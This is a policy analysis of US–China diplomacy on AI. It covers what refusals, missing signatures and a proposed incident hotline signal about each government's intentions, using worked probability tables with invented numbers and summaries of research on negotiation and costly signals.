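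Trump did much the same in Shenzhen. He told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the Chinese account of his meeting with Xi that day, Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his government's name for AI.

These positions are compatible, because a government can refuse every limit on what its companies build and still want a telephone call when a rival's system goes wrong. Trump showed resolve about the race, and the channel is some evidence that his government wasn't indifferent to accidents. The invented numbers from the first worked example give an idea of how strong that evidence is, assuming that, for each type of state, the decision about limits is independent of the decision about the hotline.

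| What the rival sees | Resolve | Weakness | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The state rejects limits | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| It rejects limits but accepts a hotline | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| It rejects limits but accepts a hotline that exists only on paper | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

In the third row, the probability of indifference falls by half because an indifferent state would accept a real hotline only 30 per cent of the time. The last row is based on the assumption that every type would be equally willing to promise a hotline that required nothing of it, so the promise would not change the rival's estimates.

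When the governments announced the September 2026 channel, it was closer to the last row. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that they still had to settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. A state that agrees to report a runaway model within hours, and to describe what went wrong, accepts some embarrassment and gives away some information. Only a commitment like that would distinguish it from a state that doesn't care. Even a working channel shows little until someone uses it, and China didn't answer the crisis line during the 2023 balloon incident.

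The same test applies to Xi, who has said more about safety than Trump but has had to give up just as little. His call in Shenzhen for AI to remain "under human control" required no concession from him. A government that believes it is behind may also find it easy to support rules for the most advanced systems, because they would bind its rival first. Like Trump's statements, Xi's are therefore weaker evidence of how concerned he is about safety than they sound.

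The two governments describe their main result in Shenzhen differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. Anyone who cites Shenzhen as proof that China accepts limits on military AI is therefore relying on an American official's account. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments confirmed the same commitment.

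### The round due in November

After Xi's visit, the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". This small difference could affect whether a government is judged to have missed the appointment. For example, an unannounced call between technical staff in October would satisfy the American wording but not the Chinese.

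In October the two sides discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models. The leaders then met, and neither Bessent's description nor the Chinese account mentioned a separate round of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

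It is therefore unclear whether the round took place. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or held a technical meeting without announcing it. Marco Rubio's remark that month about conversations "at a technical level" is consistent with either possibility. They may also have let the date pass without holding talks. Both governments could tell what had happened, so the uncertainty is mainly a problem for outsiders.

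Even if the round did slip, a rival could conclude very little from the delay yet. The leaders had just met, neither government had blamed the other, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A delay of a few weeks is likely whether a government is determined, weak, uninterested or short of staff. A rival would learn more if trade talks continued into 2027 while one government kept declining dates for the AI dialogue, because the general state of relations could no longer explain the absence. Pre-release testing would be a useful subject to watch. Bessent has said he wants to discuss it, and Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin article that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a system. If a government kept avoiding a subject on which both countries had published proposals, it would have to give a better reason than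 scheduling.

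## What do absences and missing signatures at multilateral AI meetings signal?

Unlike a bilateral meeting, an AI summit goes ahead even if China or the United States declines to take part. When the Paris AI summit ended in February 2025, 60 governments, including China's, signed its closing statement. The United States and Britain did not, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette.

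A state usually loses less by refusing a summit than by refusing a bilateral meeting, because it may still benefit from what the others agree to. If 60 armies test their AI weapons more carefully, an army that has promised nothing is also a little safer from their accidents. The invented numbers below show how this changes what a rival can learn from a refusal. Safety talks are worth 4 to a state that worries about accidents and nothing to an indifferent one. Taking part subtracts 2 for either state, because it has to reveal information or accept some restraint.

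| | Worried state | Indifferent state |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from refusing bilateral talks, which then don't happen | 4 | 0 |
| Loss from refusing a summit, which goes ahead and still gives it 3 of the 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Saving from refusing either | 2 | 2 |

A rival can't learn whether a state is worried or indifferent from its refusal to attend the summit, because both kinds of state skip it. Refusing bilateral talks would reveal indifference, since a worried state attends those.

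The example fits a small military power better than a large one. The United States would gain much less from a summit that China also skipped, since Chinese systems are among those it most needs to be safe. But the largest powers have another reason to refuse. RBC-Ukraine reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma because governments see the need for restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. In the standard version of that game, each side does better by refusing limits whatever the other does, so both refuse even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

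A government at a summit is talking to allies, customers and voters as well as rivals. In Paris, DW reported, US Vice President JD Vance told Europeans not to regulate too heavily and warned countries tempted by cheap technology from authoritarian states that they would be chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". The warning was about China but aimed mainly at other countries, so a Chinese official who treated the speech as a message about American intentions towards China could easily have read too much into it.

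### Who signed and who did not

The table below combines the UN votes listed in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the endorsements recorded in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and figures from the summit hosts.

| Text | United States | China | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Over 50 states |
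| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Declined | 54 states by March 2024 |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | 61 states |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | 60 governments |
| UN panel and dialogue on AI, August 2025 | No vote | No vote | Adopted by consensus |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | 167 to 5 |
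| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | 164 to 6 |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Did not support | Did not support | No nuclear-armed state in favour |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 45 states |

Neither country has consistently joined or stayed out, but an observer who looked only at A Coruña would miss this. Waldersee wrongly reported that China had stayed out of both earlier REAIM documents. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* agrees with RSIS that China endorsed the first. An observer who believed Waldersee would see a fixed Chinese policy and not ask what changed in 2024.

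A country may also be absent because the host did not invite it. South Korea excluded Russia from the Seoul meeting over its invasion of Ukraine, so Russia's missing signature there is not evidence of its views on AI.

### Two refusals in Paris

Unlike the United States, Britain explained why it did not sign the Paris declaration. A British minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the challenge AI poses to national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

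Not everybody believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to identify anything in the declaration that the government could disagree with, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied the obvious suspicion that Britain was following Washington (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025)). Britain's later conduct supports the denial. A year after Paris, it endorsed the A Coruña text, which deals directly with security, while the United States did not endorse it.

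The American refusal is harder to interpret. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported that Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes widespread speculation that the administration disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity. If that was why the United States didn't sign, the missing signature reflected American domestic politics and gave almost no indication of how seriously Washington took AI risks.

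### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

China sent Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of its foreign ministry's arms control department, to the Seoul summit in September 2024. He called on the major powers to be prudent and avoid an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). China then declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action. When a reporter asked about it the day after the summit, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman said that others had recognised China's principles well, but she gave no reason for not endorsing the text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024).

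Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* attributes China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. China accepted human control in the Lima statement two months later, so it had apparently objected to something narrower than the principle. A rival could therefore have misread the refusal as a sign that China wanted to automate its nuclear forces. The Blueprint covered "all actions" concerning nuclear employment (quoted in GZERO Media, 2024), which could include much more than the decision to use the weapons. In Lima, China also got the same promise from the United States, in a meeting between the two countries' leaders.

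China did not endorse the A Coruña text, even though that text left out the nuclear passage. Either China had objections beyond the nuclear language all along, or it had acquired a new one by 2026. The American refusal could have prompted a new objection, since China had little reason to accept principles that its main rival had just declined.

#### Smaller delegations and fewer signatures

The United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. But a deputy head of the arms control department again led China's delegation, this time Li Chijiang (Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). An observer would therefore have seen a downgrade in the size of China's delegation but not in the rank of its leader.

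The American position had changed more. The United States had helped to drive the first two summits, but Just Security expected it to do little at the third. A month earlier, its Department of War had published an AI strategy that mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle and limited the military to "any lawful use". But the A Coruña text did not obviously conflict with American views. Its opening paragraph, published by REAIM (2026), credits military AI with helping to protect civilians and support better decisions. The US government had told the UN much the same in 2025, adding that AI would make arms control agreements easier to trust. Washington seems to have objected more to joint statements of this kind than to the contents of this one.

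A smaller share of states signed in A Coruña, without the United States, than in Seoul. In Seoul, 61 of the 96 countries present (64 per cent) backed the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. In A Coruña, 35 of 85 (41 per cent) signed on the day. The total had reached 40 when RSIS wrote about it later that month, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. At least ten states therefore signed late, and a rival that drew conclusions from their missing signatures on the day would have been wrong about them.

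Some of the others may have held back because of the tension between Washington and its allies that delegates described to Waldersee. Comparing two lists gives this idea some support. Bruun and colleagues name 50 main sponsors of the UN's December 2025 resolution on military AI, and 38 of them appear on Spain's list. The missing twelve include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia and may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington over a non-binding document. However, Finland and Romania signed despite similar worries about Russia, and some of the twelve may not have gone to A Coruña.

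### An American declaration without China

On the last day of the Hague summit in February 2023, the Biden administration released its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). The declaration contained ten measures for responsible behaviour. China endorsed the summit's Call to Action but declined to join the American declaration.

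This is close to a controlled comparison, because the two documents appeared in the same week, dealt with the same subject and were not legally binding. If China had been indifferent to military AI, or determined to avoid any statement about it, it would probably have treated them alike. But the American document was more specific and came from a rival, and China may have disliked either feature. Wang, a reporter for the South China Morning Post, found that analysts favoured specificity as the explanation. They thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options.

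The United States went ahead without China. By March 2024 its declaration on responsible military use of AI had 54 endorsers, and officials from 60 countries met in the United States to plan three working groups (Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). The Biden administration also held separate talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. China lost little by refusing to endorse the declaration, because it was left out of one forum but not the other. In 2025, after Trump took office, the United States abandoned the declaration and the process stopped, so China no longer had anything to refuse.

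### The argument over the United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. The United States could have requested a vote but didn't. A month earlier, in its AI Action Plan, it had criticized international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

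On 24 September, the day before the dialogue's launch, the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). The United States did not attend the launch. The following February, Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi and repeated that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States also voted against the members of the UN panel that month.

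#### The American case

Kratsios argued that bureaucratic management would not produce the benefits of AI and that each country should decide its own policy. He offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that the administration saw UN bodies as open to Chinese influence and hoped to set the world's standards by selling American technology instead.

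The UN panel can't impose anything, since its reports are not meant to be prescriptive, and its mandate excludes military AI. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what such bodies could lead to. In October 2025 the United States voted against the resolution on military AI, which it had supported the year before, saying the text "risks starting down" a path towards central control of the technology and of American forces. This is Fearon's ratchet problem, in which one concession invites demands for another.

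A rival could reasonably infer from the United States' choice to stand nearly alone that it is determined to keep AI out of the UN's control. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because a government that didn't care about the UN could have sat through the launch and ignored the results. CSIS points out that the dialogue would have been an easy gesture. The administration may also have enjoyed the applause at home. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, praised the speech as respectful but firm.

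The United States' attitude to AI risks is a separate matter. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", which is fairly direct evidence that he gave it little weight. But in June 2026 a State Department official said the United States saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", and by September it had agreed to an incident channel with China. A Chinese official who took the Security Council speech to mean that Washington would not discuss any AI danger with anyone would have been wrong within a year.

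#### The Chinese case

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should agree on norms by consensus, and attacked "unilateralism and protectionism". He also condemned technological barriers, clearly referring to American export controls. China argued that AI governance would become a game for rich countries unless every nation took part.

This position also suits China's interests. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) observes that a larger role for the UN would help stop American companies and the American government from deciding the rules. A larger UN role also appeals to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. The position places few constraints on China. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Sulima Samujłło (2026) finds that Chinese diplomats use deliberately ambiguous language, which limits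 outside scrutiny and leaves the government free to do as it likes at home.

China's attendance is thus weak evidence that it worries about AI risks, for the same reason that many refusals are weak evidence of indifference. It signed at The Hague and in Paris, where the texts required little of signatories. It declined to sign in Seoul over the issue of nuclear weapons, and it abstained on a resolution anticipating negotiations on autonomous weapons.

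### Does an empty chair give away influence?

The administration's strategy relies on UN bodies staying weak without the United States. If they grow stronger anyway, or if China builds an alternative, the American absence will have left China to shape the rules. CSIS thought in 2025 that Washington had worsened a leadership vacuum that China appeared ready to fill.

A month after Kratsios's speech, Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit, according to China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). China and 28 other states formed the organization in July 2026. The timing seems to support the warning about a vacuum.

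But China might well have founded such a body anyway. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when the United States was still active in nearly every forum, and CSIS finds that China has taken broadly the same line since. Chinese researchers launched a national AI safety network in the same week as the Paris summit, and Beijing issued a global action plan three days after the American plan. Both would have taken longer than that to prepare, so neither can have been simply a response to an American refusal.

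Other countries had their own reasons to want an international body. In Geneva in June 2026, the former American official R. David Edelman heard delegates call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He told Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that countries with few resources feel they are given AI rules without having a say in them. An American delegate's presence would not have removed that complaint, but an attractive American offer might have drawn some of these countries away from a Chinese one.

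The organisation's membership is therefore a better test of American influence than its existence is. It has 29 founding members, about half as many as the 54 states that backed the American declaration in 2024. The comparison favours the United States, because joining an organisation is a bigger commitment for a government than endorsing a page of principles. The evidence of lost influence would be stronger if states that had endorsed the American declaration joined the Chinese organisation and then adopted its technical standards. If most of the members were already close to Beijing, the American absence probably changed little.

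A state that refuses to take part in talks gives up influence to a rival only where the rival wants to take its place. When the United States stepped back from the military talks at REAIM, China did not take its place, but sent a smaller delegation and declined to sign. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started and hosted the first two summits, took the subject to the General Assembly themselves. Horowitz and Kahn urge such middle powers to continue without worrying much about whether the great powers join, and suggest that REAIM could take over training and advice that the American declaration used to provide.

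Some American influence remained after the diplomats left. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the UN dialogue. Microsoft's president used it to promote private investment in AI infrastructure, and Meta encouraged other countries to follow the American action plan.

### Did signing predict anything?

Over a few months, a state's refusal to back one text was a good predictor that it would not back the next. Five states voted against the UN's resolution on military AI in December 2025 and five abstained. None of the ten is on Spain's list of endorsers from A Coruña, although some may not have attended.

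Signatures were a poorer guide to what states did later. The United States signed in The Hague and Seoul and wrote the Political Declaration, then reversed its position when its government changed. They were an even worse guide on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France all endorsed the Seoul text, including its passage on human control, and China did not. A year later Mexico asked the General Assembly to treat AI in nuclear command systems as an urgent problem, and none of the four supported the resolution. A rival that had used the Seoul signatures to predict the votes would have been wrong about three of the four countries, although those three may have accepted the principle and disliked the forum.

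Domestic policy doesn't clearly separate the countries that signed from those that refused, either. The United States refused to sign in A Coruña but still has a directive on autonomous weapons. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a later presidential memorandum ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In that analysis, the order leaves room to adjust the rules on human oversight, which could become looser or stricter. Britain refused to sign in Paris while promising AI legislation, and Twycross wrote that it wanted to lead the world in AI security.

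Even if signatories did behave more carefully, the signature might not be the cause. Governments find it easiest to endorse principles they already follow, so a list of signatories partly reflects which governments were already careful. The A Coruña text encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security permits. To check whether signing makes a difference, researchers could compare how much of this information the 45 endorsers published before and after February 2026, and do the same for China, the United States and the others that attended but did not sign.

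## What does refusing cost, and how can the signal be made clearer?

A government can have good reasons to refuse talks even when its rival will draw the wrong conclusion. Mnookin proposes six questions for deciding whether to negotiate and applies them to two refusals by President George W. Bush. In 2001, Bush refused to bargain with the Taliban. After the United States confronted North Korea in October 2002 with evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme, North Korea asked for two-way talks, and he refused.

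| Question | Taliban, 2001 | North Korea, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the United States most want? | To prevent more terrorist attacks | To stop North Korea using or selling nuclear weapons |
| What is its best alternative to talks? | An invasion with wide international support | A war with up to a million casualties in Seoul, or sanctions that probably wouldn't work |
| Could a deal be better for both sides? | Very unlikely, since similar demands had failed since 1998 | Yes, a nuclear freeze in return for aid, recognition and a promise not to attack |
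| Is the other side reliable? | It probably could not or would not deliver | No, but experts thought they could check a freeze |
| What would talking cost? | Credibility, and support at home and among allies | It might encourage nuclear blackmail by others |
| Would talking be legitimate and moral? | It would reward a regime complicit in the attacks | It would reward a brutal regime that had broken an agreement |

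Mnookin thinks Bush was right to refuse to talk to the Taliban but wrong to refuse to talk to North Korea, mainly because the alternatives to talking to North Korea were so poor. North Korea joined talks with five other countries in August 2003 but still tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, so events didn't settle whether refusing had been a mistake.

A government that refuses AI talks can usually carry on as before, which is comfortable until there is a serious accident. Refusing to negotiate limits on the most advanced systems can be reasonable by Mnookin's standards, because neither side could easily check the other's compliance and both might have to reveal secrets. Refusing an incident hotline is harder to justify, because it would benefit both sides and require little trust. Mnookin would start with a presumption in favour of talking, since people tend to exaggerate the drawbacks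 of negotiating and underestimate the benefits.

### What sceptics fear from talks

Kimmel favours AI talks but takes the sceptics seriously. They argue that China has little reason to give anything up and that long negotiations let it delay changes it doesn't want. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, perhaps to look responsible or to put off binding rules. They may also use the same words differently. A call for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting users or protecting a domestic industry from foreigners. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to knowingly support the theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. The agreement was short-lived and impossible to enforce, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

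But talks can stall a government only if it holds back while they continue. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so the prospect of AI talks evidently didn't stop it. Domestic regulation may be easier to stall, because a government can tell its critics that negotiators are already working on the problem.

*Diplomacy Derailed* (Maller, 2010) notes that some critics also see talking to hostile governments as appeasement that signals acceptance of their actions. This objection matters most for regimes that want recognition, such as the Taliban. Washington and Beijing already recognise each other, so an AI meeting could give either little more than a reputation for being responsible.

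Espionage is a more serious worry. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, was among the former officials who argued in July 2026 that AI talks would give Washington insight into China's programme. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A sceptic could turn this argument against talks, since Chinese delegates could also learn about American vulnerabilities. Governments can limit what their delegates discuss, but the delegates' questions still reveal what their government is worried about.

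### What a government loses by staying away

Maller argues that a government that cuts diplomatic contact loses information about the other state and some of its ability to communicate with and influence that state. Economic sanctions may also become less effective. American Diplomacy's *The Importance of Maintaining Diplomatic Relations* (2009) gives the example of Iran, where the United States had gone 30 years without trained diplomats. It argues that American officials understood Iranian politics even less in 2009 than in the 1990s, when Iran quietly began its nuclear programme.

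These losses are hard to measure. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, points out that researchers struggle to separate the effects of diplomacy from those of power and interests. Governments tend to cut contact with hostile states, which would be hard to understand or influence even with contact. Malis also argues that American diplomats want good relations with their host countries more than other officials do, and that they have substantial influence over policy. If so, a government that puts nobody in charge of AI talks also loses an internal advocate for cooperation, which some sceptics would welcome.

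Missing an AI meeting does much less damage than closing an embassy. Americans can test the models that Chinese companies publish without meeting any Chinese officials. Talks are more useful for finding out what nobody publishes, such as which incidents would alarm the other government and who there would answer the phone.

### How to refuse without being misread

A government that still prefers to refuse can make its reasons clearer, first by naming a condition its rival can meet. In 2002 the Bush administration demanded that North Korea "completely and verifiably" dismantle its nuclear programme before two-way talks. Mnookin objected that the two countries could only set up a verification system by talking. The Chinese demand of August 2026 had a similar flaw, because officials from the two countries would have had to meet and compare their rules to prove that American companies were held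 to the same safety and audit requirements as Chinese ones.

The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a commentator's more practical terms for cooperation. One is reciprocity, with both countries sharing methods for testing models and reporting incidents, rather than China "being folded passively into" a system that the United States had designed alone. Another is a limited scope, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. Washington could largely satisfy both terms by proposing a suitable agenda, and outsiders could see whether it had. If China still stayed away, it would need another explanation for refusing. Setting such terms is therefore risky for a government that never intends to talk, so a rival has some reason to believe they are sincere.

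#### Keeping a smaller channel open

The refusing government can also let its experts keep meeting. Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. These Track II dialogues suit a government that fears looking weak, because it can deny that the participants speak for it. For the same reason, they are only modest evidence that it wants to cooperate. The evidence would be stronger if the government sent a serving official to observe or let scientists from its own testing institutes take part.

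Official contact can also continue at a technical level. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that China and the United States can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. Their model is the two countries' agreement to consult on military safety at sea. But China cancelled meetings under that agreement in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which shows that other disputes can interrupt even this kind of dialogue.

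MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries exchange technical best practices without negotiating anything. The exchange would exclude export controls and open-source policy, and would involve both senior officials and technical experts. A government could refuse to negotiate limits and still join such an exchange, which would make its refusal look less like indifference.

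#### Paying for credibility

A refusal is also easier to interpret if the government takes costly action on AI risk on its own. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of the four kinds of costly signal. A government can publicly commit to testing AI models, which ties its hands, or build testing facilities, which is a sunk cost. Tracking how data centres use AI chips is an installment cost. Investing in models whose workings are easier to understand is a reducible cost.

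A government that has refused talks could use testing facilities to show that it isn't indifferent, since an indifferent government would have little use for them. But the facilities may also help companies build better products, and a rival could then dismiss them as industrial policy.

CSET warns that such signals are noisy and that openness can conflict with security. A government that publishes its test results, for example, may show a rival where its systems fail. Private companies also lead much of AI development, and their interests may differ from their government's. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that governments and companies can send a powerful signal by acting together. If a government refused talks while its leading AI companies began publishing reports of their accidents, a rival would have some reason to think the country took the danger seriously.

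#### When reassurance is hardest

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is a much harder case. In the paper's model, a state is about to gain overwhelming power, and its rival can start a war to prevent this. The state may be aggressive, or it may be restrained, with no wish to use that power against its rival. The table applies the model with invented numbers.

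| | Restrained state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from dominating its rival | 0 | 10 |
| Loss if the rival attacks first | 4 | 4 |
| Most it would pay to prevent that attack | 4 | 14 |

A state can't prove good intentions here by accepting a loss up front, because an aggressive state would accept a larger loss than a restrained one to be left alone. A penalty that applies only if the state attacks works better. If the penalty is above 10, even an aggressive state does better not to attack, so its rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

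But few penalties are that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States would have little to fear from other countries. Patell and Guest suggest storing American AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its word. They admit that the United States might not agree to send enough chips abroad to matter, and that it might take them back by force. A state's intentions could also change once it had so much power.

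Patell and Guest think that weaker measures could be enough if rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible or whether the United States would use it. Most governments that refuse AI talks today are in this easier position. Rivals should still be careful about treating gestures that involve sacrifice as proof of good intentions. Patell and Guest also point out that regular diplomacy helps a government learn whether others believe its assurances. A government that refuses talks and relies on its own actions may not learn that those actions have failed to reassure anyone.

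### Learning by testing a rival

A government can learn something about a rival that refuses to talk. Reich's *Dynamic Screening* argues that states learn about each other gradually during a crisis by watching how long the other keeps negotiating. In the model, either of two states can start a war, concede or wait at any moment. Waiting takes some effort, and conceding becomes more damaging as the crisis goes on. A very determined state soon goes to war because it expects to do well by fighting. A state with little determination concedes early, in case its rival attacks first. The states in between negotiate longest, so the longer a rival keeps talking, the more likely it is to be moderately determined.

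This differs from costly signalling theory, in which determined states make a special effort to prove their determination. Reich thinks they seldom do, because they have the least to gain from avoiding war. Other states therefore see effort put into diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

The model doesn't transfer directly to AI talks, because a state that leaves them early usually carries on with its own programme, as an indifferent state would. But a government can still learn more from a series of its rival's choices than from one. If the rival refuses broad talks, the government can then offer something smaller and less demanding. If the rival objected to the limits or secrets at stake in the broad talks, it should be willing to accept an offer that involves neither.

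The offer should be sincere and, at first, private. American officials learned nothing new about China by photographing China's empty chairs in 2020. A government that makes a modest private offer is also less likely to look desperate.

### A test using the incident channel

The US and China could both plausibly need an AI hotline. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes hypothetical cases. In one, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military might want to tell Chinese forces that the drone's actions were unintended. In another, China learns that an advanced AI system in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

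The two governments have agreed in principle to a channel for such incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Either government could use those missing details to test the other.

The government could first propose a monthly test call between duty officers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, so the calls would be useful even if they revealed nothing about either side's motives. If the other side agreed, the government could then propose that each side report serious incidents in technical detail.

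The table starts from the rival's beliefs after a refusal of broad talks in the first worked example. The chances of accepting each offer are invented, on the assumption that a resolute state would accept the calls and might well agree to the reports, which put no limits on its programme. A weak state would accept the calls but would not want the reports to reveal how poor its systems were, and an indifferent state would often not bother with either. The two decisions are treated as independent for each type.

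| | Resolve | Weakness | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a refusal of broad talks | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Chance of accepting test calls | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Chance of accepting detailed reports | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Belief if it refuses test calls | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| Belief if it accepts calls but refuses reports | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Belief if it accepts both | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

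For example, the chance that the state is weak, accepts the calls and refuses the reports is 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.18. The corresponding chances are 0.144 for a resolute state and 0.098 for an indifferent one. Dividing 0.18 by the sum of the three, 0.422, gives a 0.43 chance that a state is weak if it accepts the calls and refuses the reports.

The government offering the calls learns most if the other side refuses them, because almost any state that cared about accidents would accept. If the other side accepts the calls but refuses the reports, weakness becomes the most likely explanation, but only by a small margin. It could then help to make a third offer, for reports that cover what happened and whether the danger is over but leave out how the system works. A state hiding a poor programme would have less reason to refuse those. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*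 makes a provisional case for a formal but lightweight notification system, which would suit this step.

#### What could spoil the test

China didn't answer the military crisis line during the balloon incident of 2023, so the test could easily mislead during another quarrel between the two countries. Starting the calls in a quiet month would be better. If the calls later stopped, the government should check whether other contacts had stopped in the same week.

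Administrative confusion is harder to rule out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can endorse cooperation and still make no progress if no agency can evaluate models, define what counts as an incident and authorise the next step. Responsibility for AI talks seems to have moved between Chinese ministries by September 2026, so an American proposal could have gone to the wrong office. Before treating silence as a refusal, the sender should ask for an acknowledgement and try another ministry if none comes.

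The other side may also recognise the test. An indifferent government might accept the calls in order to look responsible, but let an untrained officer answer them. The sender could check by asking a question the officer would need to pass on to an expert and timing the answer.

### Which subjects could sustain talks?

A refusal is more informative when most people expected the two sides to cooperate on the subject. In 2026, Kimmel polled 13 experts about 12 possible subjects for a US–China dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues. They rated each subject from 1 to 5 for its value and for the chance that official talks would make progress.

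Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials thought only two subjects had a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. When Kimmel combined the ratings for value and feasibility, four subjects did best:

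- AI that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on AI models to prevent biological threats
- dangers from terrorists and other non-state groups
- nuclear risk

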